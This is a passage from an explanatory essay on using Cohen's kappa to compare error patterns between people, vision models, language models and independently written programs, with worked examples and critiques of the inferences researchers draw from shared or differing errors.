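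The other benchmark that Klein and colleagues re-examined, Brain-Score, ranks networks by how closely they resemble the primate visual system and its behaviour. It uses the same human data and divides each model's κ by the κ between people. Brain-Score does not store the models' individual answers, so the researchers had to simulate them. They knew each model's κ and the people's accuracy, but they knew only a range for the model's own accuracy, so they used the midpoint. A network trained on pairs of images and captions came first, but the intervals below it were so wide that any other model in the top ten could have been second.

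The gap between people and models has narrowed since then, and part of it, though statistically solid, came from the conditions of the comparison. Wolff and colleagues took a model with a κ of 0.28 on Model-vs-Human and blurred its input images without retraining it. κ rose to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. The people had seen each image for only 200 milliseconds, and human vision picks up little fine detail in that time, so Wolff and colleagues argue that the blur gave the model roughly the information that people had. But the blur also lowered the model's accuracy from 78 to 72 percent, the average for people, and in their data models tended to reach their highest κ when their accuracy matched people's. It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement came from better-matched inputs and how much from better-matched accuracy.

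### Shared preferences for certain answers

Suppose two classifiers see equal numbers of cats and dogs, and both answer "dog" every time. Both are right on every dog and wrong on every cat, so each has an accuracy of 50 percent. Because they get the same images right, κ is 1, even though neither has used anything in the images.

This is an extreme case of response bias, a tendency to prefer some answers whatever the input. Milder biases also raise κ. If two classifiers each recognise 95 percent of the dogs but only 25 percent of the cats, and their errors are otherwise unrelated, κ is about 0.51.

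Signal detection theory, the standard account of simple choices in psychophysics, separates bias from the evidence behind a choice. In this theory, a system deciding between "car" and "chair" reduces the image to one number, its decision variable, and answers "car" if that number is above some criterion. Bias is a shift in the criterion, which changes the system's answers but not its decision variable.

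Decision variable correlation measures how closely two systems' decision variables rise and fall together across images. It compares images within one category, because any two systems that can tell cars from chairs will show a correlation across the two categories. Stephen Sebastian and Wilson Geisler introduced a version in 2018 that uses only the systems' choices. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* applies this version to a model and human observers judging which way a boundary slants. The method assumes that the two decision variables follow a joint normal distribution, and finds the correlation that best explains how often the model and the observer agree. It needs only black-box access to the model, but it works only for tasks with two answers and requires many trials at constant difficulty.

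Qian and colleagues extended the idea to more than two categories by computing the decision variable from the system's internal activity. For each of two macaques, they used recordings of 100 neurons in two areas of the visual cortex, made while the animal looked at 3,200 images of animals, cars, chairs and five other kinds of object. For a network, they used the last layer before the output. For each pair of categories, they found the direction in this activity that best separated the two, and used each image's position along that direction as its decision variable. Because noisy recordings weaken any correlation, they split the neurons into halves and used the agreement between the halves to correct for the noise.

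The correlation between the two monkeys was about 0.57. Forty-three networks trained on ImageNet had an average correlation of 0.29 with the monkeys, and those more accurate on ImageNet tended to have lower correlations. Networks trained on larger datasets did no better, averaging 0.24. Even the raw pixels of the images had correlations of 0.15 and 0.20 with the two monkeys, so some of the 0.29 may come from simple features of these rather artificial pictures.

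κ put the pairs in a similar order. The monkeys had only looked at the images and had made no choices, so Qian and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each monkey's neural activity, and on each network's last layer, to produce answers. κ was 0.22 between the monkeys, 0.13 between networks and monkeys, and 0.23 between networks.

The κ of 0.23 is surprising because Geirhos and colleagues had found κ as high as 0.79 between networks. Qian and colleagues attribute the difference partly to response bias. Those earlier networks chose among 1,000 narrow classes, such as breeds of dog, while people chose among 16 broad ones. Geirhos and colleagues scored each broad category by averaging the network's probabilities for the narrow classes inside it. When Qian and colleagues applied the same averaging to the line drawings, the networks gave a few answers far too often. They then trained a classifier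 on each network's last layer to choose among the 16 categories directly. Accuracy rose, the bias shrank, and κ between the networks fell substantially.

Geirhos and colleagues called their averaging rule optimal and cited a derivation. The derivation may hold where a network's probabilities are trustworthy, but it is doubtful that they are for line drawings, which look nothing like the photographs it was trained on. But the new classifiers changed the systems under study, because they learned from labelled line drawings and the original networks never had. The lower κ describes what someone could extract from the networks' last layers, and the higher κ describes the answers the networks gave when combined with the averaging rule. Someone who wants to know how a deployed model behaves may care about its biases as much as anything else.

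The method of Qian and colleagues requires access to a model's internal activity, so researchers with only black-box access cannot use it. They can instead count how often each system gives each answer and calculate κ separately for each true category. In the example with 95 and 25 percent, κ would then fall from 0.51 to about zero.

### What to report with κ

A usable report on A and B would include κ (0.47), its 95 percent interval (0.41 to 0.53), the number of images (1,000), the two accuracies (80 and 70 percent), and the highest κ possible at those accuracies (0.74). It would also include how the researcher turned each system's output into an answer, and how often each system gave each answer. A claim that one model is closer to the reference than another needs an interval for the difference in κ.

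If the reference is a group of people, the report should give their number, the κ between them and the conditions in which they saw the images. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares people and 20 models on questions about images, shows how much the conditions matter. The best models reached a κ of about 0.4 with the human consensus. The average κ between each participant and the rest was 0.63 and 0.51 in two of the viewing conditions, but 0.37 and 0.39 in the two with brief viewing. A κ of 0.4 is therefore well below human agreement in the first two conditions and slightly above it in the brief ones.

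## Do different errors show different strategies?

Suppose a researcher finds that the κ between a model and a group of people is close to zero, and that the statistical problems in the last section don't explain it. Many would conclude that the model recognises objects in a different way from people. The argument goes like this:

1. Two systems that use the same strategy make errors on the same inputs.
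2. This model and these people make errors on different inputs.
3. Therefore, they use different strategies.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Geirhos and colleagues rely on the first premise when they call similar errors necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies.

### The 2020 experiment

The best-known use of this argument is *Beyond accuracy*, in which Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They used 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin. Ten people classified each set. Two people also classified a set of ordinary photographs.

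On the cue-conflict images, pairs of people had an average κ of 0.33, while ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, which has brain-inspired feedback loops, had a κ of 0.71 with each other. CORnet-S had a κ of 0.066 with people, no better than ResNet-50's 0.068. The highest κ between CORnet-S and any person was below the lowest κ between any two people. AlexNet, a much simpler network from 2012, had a slightly higher κ with people than either network, at 0.080.

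CORnet-S had the best score on Brain-Score, partly because it predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' brains well, and it had also done well on an earlier comparison of errors. But in these results, its feedback loops seem to have made almost no difference to which cue-conflict images it got wrong.

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not reliably make more humanlike errors either. On cue-conflict images and line drawings, ImageNet accuracy explained less than 1 percent of the variation in κ. On silhouettes, κ rose with ImageNet accuracy, which explained about a quarter of the variation. On ordinary photographs, κ fell as ImageNet accuracy rose, but people and networks were both about 96 percent accurate on these images, so there were few errors to compare.

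Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks were "very likely implementing different strategies", although the difference was narrowing for silhouettes.

### Larger models

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, which introduced the Model-vs-Human benchmark. Their comparison covered 52 models and 17 sets of altered images, with 85,120 trials from 90 people. By then the best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets.

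More accurate models made more humanlike errors on only some of the image sets. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs), people were still more accurate than the models, and a model's accuracy predicted its κ with people almost perfectly. On the other 12 sets, where models had overtaken people in accuracy, more accurate models did not have a higher κ. The cap on κ probably explains part of this difference, because it falls again once a model overtakes people.

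The amount of training data mattered, but it wasn't enough on its own. CLIP, which learned by matching 400 million pictures to their captions, had some of the most humanlike errors. Noisy Student learned from 300 million pictures and was much more accurate than people, but its κ with them was low. To test whether better labels explained CLIP's result, the team used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. This network was not much more humanlike than an ordinary ResNet-50.

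On sketches, CLIP and a few other models trained on very large datasets shared more errors with people than with standard networks. So the 2020 result describes a particular generation of networks and may not hold for artificial networks in general.

*Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports that Imagen, a model that generates pictures from text, made errors closer to people's than any earlier model did, even though nobody had trained it to classify. Its κ with people on Model-vs-Human was 0.31. One suggested explanation was that learning to generate pictures leads a model to process them more as people do.

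Wolff and colleagues found a more mundane explanation. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it, which removes fine detail. When they shrank the pictures in the same way for a version of CLIP, its κ rose from 0.28 to 0.35, higher than Imagen's, even though it had no generative training.

### Three comparisons from 2026

Imagen differs from an ordinary classifier in its size, design and training data as well as in its training goal. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, tried to isolate the training goal. They trained 11 networks with the same design on the same data. A discriminative network learns how probable each label is for a given image, p(y|x). A generative one learns how probable the image itself is, p(x). A single network can learn both, because

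log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x).

Chang Ortega and colleagues gave the discriminative goal a weight of 1 − α and the generative goal a weight of α, and varied α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. On distorted pictures, κ with people was highest for networks with intermediate values of α, though still lower than Imagen's. Mixtures of the two goals also matched people best in five other comparisons, such as judgements of how glossy a surface looks, but the best α ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8.

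We can't learn much from the poor result at the generative extreme, because the network with α = 1 had no training in categorisation and its classification errors were unlikely to resemble a person's. The fall in κ at the discriminative extreme is more interesting, but the experiment had only one network at each setting, and the networks also differed in accuracy. It therefore doesn't show that the training goal changed their strategy.

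Xu and colleagues tested 31 models on 14 of the Model-vs-Human image sets to see how the comparison changes as images become harder for people. Amounts of blur and noise are difficult to compare directly, so they measured both by their effect on people's accuracy. They converted accuracy a into log odds, ln(a/(1 − a)), subtracted the average for undistorted images from the average for distorted images, and divided the difference by the standard deviation for undistorted images. For example, if people's accuracy falls from 90 to 70 percent and the standard deviation is 0.3, the score is (0.85 − 2.20)/0.3, or about −4.5.

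Models that combine images and language, such as CLIP, were the most consistently humanlike on this scale. Under moderate distortion, vision transformers were less humanlike than convolutional networks were, despite often being more accurate on clear images. Under heavy blur or noise, the convolutional networks' κ with people was close to zero. No model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

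Athreya and Malladi also found that accuracy was a poor guide to humanlike errors. If we pick two of their 45 models at random, there is a 37 percent chance that accuracy and κ rank them in opposite orders. If accuracy and κ were unrelated, the chance would be about 50 percent. The table shows some of their results for silhouettes.

| System | Accuracy (percent) | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 71.9 | 0.49 |
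| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.0 | 0.45 |
| CLIP | 75.0 | 0.45 |
| SigLIP | 83.8 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7 | 0.39 |

SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from pictures and captions. It recognised more silhouettes than CLIP but shared fewer of people's errors. The four versions of Claude Opus have similar accuracies, but their κ ranges from 0.33 to 0.59. With only 80 images, much of this variation could be chance, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic changed how its models recognise silhouettes and then changed it back.

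### How the same strategy can produce different errors

The first premise of the argument is often false if a strategy is something that two people could share, such as recognising objects by their outlines. It is true by definition if "the same strategy" means the same in every detail, including what the systems have learned, and if the systems receive the same information and make no random mistakes, because two such systems always give the same answer. But with that strict meaning we wouldn't need κ, since one difference in their errors would prove that their strategies differ. People would also count as using different strategies from each other, since the κ between them on cue-conflict images is only 0.33. The argument is therefore only useful with the broader meaning.

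Random slips can make two programs with the same strategy err on different images. Suppose two copies of a program recognise the same 750 of 1,000 images and fail on the other 250, so their κ is 1. If each copy instead ignores the image on a random 5 percent of trials and guesses one of 16 answers, their κ drops to about 0.83. If the copies would normally recognise 950 of the images, the same rate of slips lowers κ to about 0.50, because nearly half of their errors are then slips on images they can recognise.

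People make such slips when their attention wanders or they press the wrong button, and their answers can also depend on the previous trial. Wolff and colleagues point out that slips would make up a larger share of errors if people had longer to look at the images. That could make people's errors a worse guide to how they see.

Two systems can also follow the same procedure but make different errors because they have different knowledge. For example, a program might give each new photograph the label of the closest match among its stored, labelled photographs. One copy stores photographs of animals indoors, and another stores photographs of animals outdoors. Given 500 indoor and 500 outdoor photographs, each copy correctly labels all those from its familiar setting and half of the others. Both are 75 percent accurate and they have no errors in common, so κ is −0.33. Geirhos and colleagues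 interpret a negative κ as a sign of "inverse strategies", but these two programs differ only in the photographs they have stored.

Real networks can differ in this way too. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which contains photographs repainted in the styles of paintings so that texture is no longer a useful cue. On line drawings, κ was 0.10 between these two networks and 0.68 between the ordinary ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which has a different design but was trained on the same photographs.

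The two ResNets carry out the same sequence of operations, with different numbers learned in training. Whether they use different strategies depends on whether we count those numbers as part of the strategy. If we count them as knowledge instead, this is another case of one strategy producing different errors. Counting them as part of the strategy seems more natural here, because the repainted photographs were meant to teach the network to rely on shape. But even then, κ doesn't reliably show the difference in strategy, since the same two networks had a κ of 0.67 on silhouettes.

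Third, systems can make different errors because they differ in what they can see. Someone who takes off their glasses will misread different words without changing how they read. In the blurring experiment described in the last section, Wolff and colleagues made CLIP's errors more like people's without changing the network. Almost every other model they tested also became more humanlike with some blur.

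Geirhos and colleagues compare their reasoning to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things are correlated, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. But the principle doesn't imply that uncorrelated things have no common cause. Two systems may share a strategy even though noise hides its effect on their errors or something else outweighs that effect, as with the indoor and outdoor photographs.

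### How much agreement should we expect?

If two systems with the same strategy won't agree perfectly, we need to know how well they would agree. The usual standard is the agreement between people. Xu and colleagues, for example, divide each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other on the same kind of image. This is much better than comparing κ with 1, but it assumes that people share a strategy, even though some people agree quite poorly with the others.

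Athreya and Malladi compared each of their ten participants with the average of the other nine, and κ ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. 34 of the 45 models had a κ with the group above 0.313, though ResNet-50 exceeded it only by a tiny margin. If a low κ showed that a system used a different strategy, the participant with the lowest κ would have recognised silhouettes in a less human way than most of the models did. More likely, this person was careless or unfamiliar with some of the outlines.

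A better way to measure the effect of noise is to show the same person the same images twice. Suppose that a person's chance of recognising an image differs from image to image, and let p be the average chance. If the person's slips on the two occasions are independent, then

expected κ on a repeat = (variance of the chances across images) / (p(1 − p)).

The last section described people who recognise half of the images 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. The variance of these rates across images is 0.16 and p(1 − p) is 0.25, so if such a person took the test twice, the expected κ between the two runs would be 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. The expected κ between the person and an exact copy of them would also be 0.64.

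This figure also limits how high another system's expected κ with this person can be. If two systems are equally accurate, the expected κ between them can't exceed the square root of the product of their repeat κs. An equally accurate network that always gives the same answer to the same image has a repeat κ of 1, so its expected κ with this person can be at most √0.64, or 0.80.

Repeats would also help us interpret agreement between people. Suppose two people have a κ of 0.33 with each other. If each has a repeat κ of about 0.35, nearly all of their disagreement is random. If each has a repeat κ of 0.80, they differ in some stable way, perhaps in eyesight, knowledge or strategy.

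We can't tell from the cue-conflict experiment which is the case, because each person saw each image only once. Athreya and Malladi cite a repeat measurement of 0.863 for a different task, in which people choose the odd one out from three objects. But that number measures how consistent a group's most popular choice is, and a single person is probably less consistent.

Neither standard accounts for every difference between a person and a model. Repeats measure noise, but they miss the effect of short-sightedness, which is present both times. Agreement between people misses the limits of human eyesight, which they all share. Blurring the images closed more than half of the gap between CLIP's κ with people and people's κ with each other. An analysis that attributed the whole gap to strategy would have been wrong about much of it, unless CLIP's κ with people rose mainly because its accuracy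 fell.

### Performance and competence

The psychologist Chaz Firestone discusses this problem in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), using a distinction from linguistics. A person's competence is what they know or are able to do, and their performance is what they do on a particular occasion. Someone who knows English grammar can still lose track of a long sentence when tired, so that mistake doesn't show that they lack the grammar.

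Firestone argues that researchers often treat differences in performance between people and machines as differences in competence. A machine may react to image details too fine for the human eye to see, and people may then give different answers only because they never received that information. To make comparisons fairer, he recommends giving machines some human limits, giving people some machine limits, or adapting the task to each. For example, if a network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, people should choose from the same list.

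The blurring experiment follows the first of these suggestions. It also changed how the network responded to images with conflicting shape and texture. Shape bias is the share of trials on which a system names the shape, out of those on which it names either the shape or the texture. For people it is 96 percent. For CLIP it was 60 percent on sharp images and 96 percent on blurred ones. So the network could already use shape as needed to match people on this test, but the fine texture in the sharp images had often led it to answer differently.

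Firestone's distinction may make it too easy to excuse a model. Whenever a model and a person disagree, someone can say that they have the same competence and that some unknown limit caused the disagreement. This excuse is convincing only if we can identify the limit and test it. Wolff and colleagues did this fairly well. They used measurements of human vision published in 1979 to estimate how much detail people can see in 200 milliseconds. When they filtered the images to match this estimate, without choosing the filter to maximise agreement, κ was 0.365, almost the same as the 0.37 they got with the best blur. They also had a computer search for the filter that would make the network's errors most humanlike, and that filter also removed mostly fine detail.

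We also sometimes care more about which strategy a network uses than about which ones it could use. Suppose a network can recognise a tumour by its shape, as intended, but relies on texture whenever texture is available. If a hospital gives it sharp scans, which show texture, it won't use the intended strategy on them, even if it might on blurred scans.

### What a low κ supports

We can repair the first premise by adding conditions. If two systems use the same strategy, receive the same information, have the same relevant knowledge and slip equally often, they should agree with each other about as well as each agrees with itself when tested again.

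This weaker premise supports a weaker conclusion. If κ is clearly lower than we would expect from the repeats, the two systems respond differently to those images, and noise alone doesn't explain the difference. In the terms used earlier, their decision rules differ. A difference in strategy is one possible explanation, and it becomes more likely as the researcher rules out differences in eyesight, knowledge and test conditions.

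The 2020 study doesn't rule out these alternatives. Its conclusion about ResNet-50 may well be right, but the stronger evidence is that the network rarely named the shape on cue-conflict images. The low κ adds little evidence beyond that gap in accuracy.

A low κ is even less useful for rejecting a model that performs better than people. Suppose a model finds tumours by the same signs as a radiologist, but never rushes or gets tired. On 1,000 scans that all contain a tumour, it misses the 20 tumours that show none of those signs. The radiologist misses the same 20 and another 180 through haste and fatigue. κ is only 0.15, even though the model uses the intended strategy.

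## Why can unrelated systems fail on the same inputs?

As the example of the hard and easy images showed, κ can be positive just because some inputs are harder than others. Wrong labels, shared training data and copying can also make two systems fail on the same inputs, so a positive κ doesn't by itself show that they share a strategy.

### How hard inputs produce shared errors

In the 1980s, software engineers interested in N-version programming worked out the mathematics of shared failures. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the programs and uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, a majority will rarely fail on the same input.

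Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that working independently doesn't guarantee this. They imagine a large population of programmers who might have written the program. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of them whose program would fail on x. If we pick two programmers at random, each one's program fails on x with probability θ(x), and both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the probability that both fail on a random input, we average θ(x)² over all the inputs. By the definition of variance,

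probability that both fail = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure rate, so E[θ]² is the rate of joint failure we would expect if programs failed independently. Var(θ) measures how much the inputs vary in difficulty, and it is positive unless all the inputs are equally hard. So when difficulty varies, two programs will, on average, fail together more often than they would by chance, even if they were developed independently.

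For example, suppose that one fifth of the inputs are hard, with θ = 0.6, and the rest are easy, with θ = 0.05. Each system fails on 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 16 percent of the inputs. Independent systems would both fail on 0.16², or 2.6 percent. These systems both fail on 0.2 × 0.6² + 0.8 × 0.05², or 7.4 percent. If p is the average failure rate, the expected κ is

κ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p)) = 0.0484 / (0.16 × 0.84) ≈ 0.36.

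That is slightly more than the average κ of 0.33 between two people on cue-conflict images, although these systems share only the inputs. The last section used the same formula for a person who takes the same test twice. Two unrelated systems can therefore agree with each other as well as a noisy system agrees with itself, if the chance of failure varies across inputs in the same way for both.

Even high difficulty doesn't raise κ above zero unless it varies across inputs. If every input had θ = 0.6, the systems would often fail together, but κ would be zero.

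κ can also be small when the excess of joint failures is enormous. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, nobody's program fails on almost 99 percent of the inputs, and at most a tenth of the programs fail on any of the others. The average failure rate is about 0.0002. Two of these programs fail together about 145 times as often as independent ones would, but κ is only about 0.03. For engineers, the excess is still serious. If failures were independent, a majority of five programs would be wrong less than once in a billion inputs, but in this case it takes seventeen programs to do that well.

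θ doesn't tell us why an input is hard. If every programmer in the population used the same shortcut, θ would be high wherever the shortcut failed, and the shared strategy would explain the joint failures. The model shows that κ can be positive without a shared strategy, but it doesn't rule one out.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended this approach to programs written by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions replaces the variance. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out, a covariance can be negative. Suppose each method has trouble with a different fifth of the inputs, with the same failure probabilities as before: 0.6 on those inputs and 0.05 on the rest. Two programs written by different methods then fail together on only 1.35 percent of the inputs, and κ is −0.09.

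### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Many engineers still assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a program for an imaginary missile defence system. The program had to check 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain radar points fit inside a circle, and then decide whether to launch an interceptor.

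Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on more than 99 percent of the inputs.

More than one program failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Programs written at different universities also failed together. One from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of those and 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably have had none in common. κ for this pair is 0.51, the highest possible at their failure rates.

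The programs sometimes failed together because their programmers had made the same mistake. Some conditions required the program to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, because the rest of their calculations differed. The first program failed every time the second did, but if these had been their only failures, κ would have been only 0.28.

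Another shared mistake rarely caused joint failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result after rounding. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

Different mistakes can also cause joint failures. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures back to the code. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, but other joint failures came from errors that seemed quite different. These errors caused failures on the same inputs because certain inputs cause trouble in several parts of the problem. For example, if three points lie almost on a line, one program could fail by misjudging the angle between them, and another by mishandling a division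 by the nearly zero area of their triangle when finding the radius of a circle.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students strongly criticized the experiment. They argued that better development methods would have prevented most of the faults, and that identical faults were rare in their own programs. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that faults don't have to be identical to make programs fail together. Many of the faults that caused joint failures in their experiment had looked unrelated. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

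Estimates of how often programmers share a fault vary widely. In a preliminary count, Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults in their programs involved two or more programs. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 faults in 20 programs, of which fewer than 12 percent were correlated. Most of these shared faults were trivial, and the two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson thought that ambiguity had not contributed to their shared faults, because they had corrected their specification after an earlier experiment.

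### The same problem forty years later

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the missile problem to AI coding agents. They used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. There were 429 inputs on which two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

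Most of the faulty programs made errors on the same two conditions, both about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If one angle of the triangle is greater than 90 degrees, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter. A program that uses the larger circle will sometimes report that the points don't fit when they do.

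Here the shared errors did reflect a shared procedure, at least for this step. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. An exact match is better evidence of a common mistake than the partial overlaps of 1986. But Ron and colleagues identified the mistake by reading the code, which someone with only black-box access could not do.

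*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of problems. Twelve language models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. After removing solutions that failed basic tests, the researchers measured how often each pair of solutions to a problem failed the same tests. On average, this exceeded chance by 2.04 standard deviations for ordinary tests and 3.39 for edge cases, such as the largest input allowed.

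They conclude that failures are more closely aligned on difficult inputs. But their score rises with the number of tests, and each problem had about 21 edge cases and only ten ordinary tests. A correlation that gives a score of 2.04 on ten tests would give about 3.0 on 21, so the larger number of tests may explain most of the difference. When they examined the code by hand, they also found that solutions with different failure patterns often had the same underlying fault, as with the straight-line mistake in 1986.

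### When the labels are wrong

As we saw earlier, a few wrong labels can make two accurate classifiers appear to share errors.

Suppose that the answer key has wrong labels for 20 of 1,000 images, and that two classifiers make unrelated errors. For simplicity, suppose also that neither classifier's answer ever matches a wrong label in the key, so both are marked wrong on all 20 images. κ then depends on how accurate the classifiers are.

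| True accuracy of both classifiers | Accuracy according to the key | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 78.4 percent | 0.07 |
| 95 percent | 93.1 percent | 0.28 |
| 99 percent | 97.0 percent | 0.66 |
| 100 percent | 98.0 percent | 1.00 |

Better classifiers make fewer real errors, so mislabeled inputs account for a larger share of their apparent errors. Measures that compare the wrong answers themselves don't solve this problem. If a photograph of a wolf is labeled "husky" and both classifiers answer "wolf", they seem to make the same mistake.

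In the software experiments, the gold program supplied the labels. If it alone had been wrong on some input, all the correct programs would have seemed to fail there. We can be fairly confident that this didn't happen in 1986, because six programs agreed with the gold program on all one million inputs. One case in the 2026 experiment is less clear. The specification allowed two ways of comparing an angle with a threshold, which are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ after rounding. The reference program used one, and some of the programs marked as failing used the other.

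Wrong or idiosyncratic labels are a greater danger when the task requires judgement. In one part of their study, Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and treated the difference as the model's error. These errors correlated at about 0.65 between models from different companies. But the same human rating goes into both errors, so if it is unusually high, both models appear to have rated the résumé too low. If the two models' ratings and the human ratings were all unrelated but equally variable, the errors would still have a correlation of 0.5.

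Using a model to judge other models' answers creates a similar problem. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model mark answers without an answer key. It accepted 71 percent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67 percent of those from a large Llama model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had a key, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. When a judge shares a model's mistake, it may mark the mistake as correct. If two other models are right where the judge is wrong, they can appear to share an error.

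### Shared data, descent and copying

Networks trained on the same data can acquire the same weaknesses. On line drawings, for example, a ResNet-50 shared far more errors with a VGG-16 trained on the same photographs than with another ResNet-50 trained on repainted ones. The training data seem to have mattered more than the architecture in this case, although the repainting may also have changed the strategy the second ResNet-50 learned.

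Kim and colleagues looked for similar effects in language models. They compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on one leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second, against random baselines of 13 and 33 percent.

On the first leaderboard, this agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. These effects are separate because the analysis controlled for both, along with accuracy and other characteristics. But a company's models may share training data, training methods or an ancestor model, so the figures don't isolate any one of these causes.

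Models with a common origin can choose the same wrong answer almost every time they both err. A Llama model that can process images chose the same wrong answer as the text-only model it came from on 97 percent of the questions both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X, from a company called Writer, both got about 22 percent of the questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between these two models, but it is hard to believe that there is none.

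Two models with a common ancestor may well share a strategy, since one began as a copy of the other or both began as copies of a third. But their agreement doesn't show whether the shared strategy is the intended one. If the ancestor used a shortcut, all its descendants might use it too, and comparing them with each other would never reveal this.

In distillation, developers train one model on another's answers, and the second model can learn the first one's mistakes without learning the strategy that caused them. Suppose a calculator has a faulty multiplication circuit. Someone prints its answers for all pairs of whole numbers up to 100 and writes a program that looks them up. The program doesn't multiply anything, but on those inputs it makes the same errors as the calculator, so κ is 1.

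Real models copy their teachers imperfectly. Goel and colleagues trained larger language models on the answers of smaller ones. The larger models became more accurate than their teachers, so they can't have copied every mistake. The ResNet-50 trained on CLIP's labels also didn't become much more humanlike. Training on another model's answers may therefore explain shared errors, but we can't assume that it does.

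A language model may also make the same errors as people because it learned from text that people wrote. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. A language model might give the same answer because it also subtracts $1.00 from $1.10, or because its training text often includes this puzzle together with people's usual mistake. The error is the same in both cases, but the model does something like what people do only in the first.

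### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate language models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found the same using CAPA, a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy. On the second leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average did so about 74 percent of the time. Belonging to the same company added only about 2 percentage points.

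This could mean that the best models are converging on the same strategies. But strong models also fail on different questions than weak models do. Weak models miss many ordinary questions, where their guesses may scatter over the options, while strong models mostly miss questions where a wrong option is very tempting or the answer key is wrong.

Wrong answer keys alone can make models' agreement on apparent errors rise steeply with accuracy. Suppose that 2 percent of four-option questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and that two models otherwise make unrelated errors, spread evenly over the wrong options. If both models' true accuracy is 50 percent, they will choose the same answer on 34 percent of the questions that both appear to get wrong. This rises to 46 percent at 80 percent accuracy and 87 percent at 95 percent accuracy. Wrong keys can't easily explain an average agreement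 of 60 percent across 71 models, though, because many of those models made plenty of genuine mistakes. Tempting wrong options or common training probably explain much of the rest.

Recent models also share many errors. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They altered the questions, for example by rewording them or reordering the options. Both models were wrong on 282 of 4,264 items, whereas independent errors would have overlapped on about 45. Assuming the models had similar error rates, κ was about 0.6.

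The paper gives a lower ratio of 3.54 to 1 because it counts only the 159 shared errors on which both models were also consistent across the variants of a question. The expected 45 includes all shared errors, so it is better compared with all 282 observed, which gives a ratio of about 6.3. But the 4,264 items came from at most 800 original questions. One question that both models misunderstood could count as up to ten shared errors, so the result is less certain than the number of items suggests.

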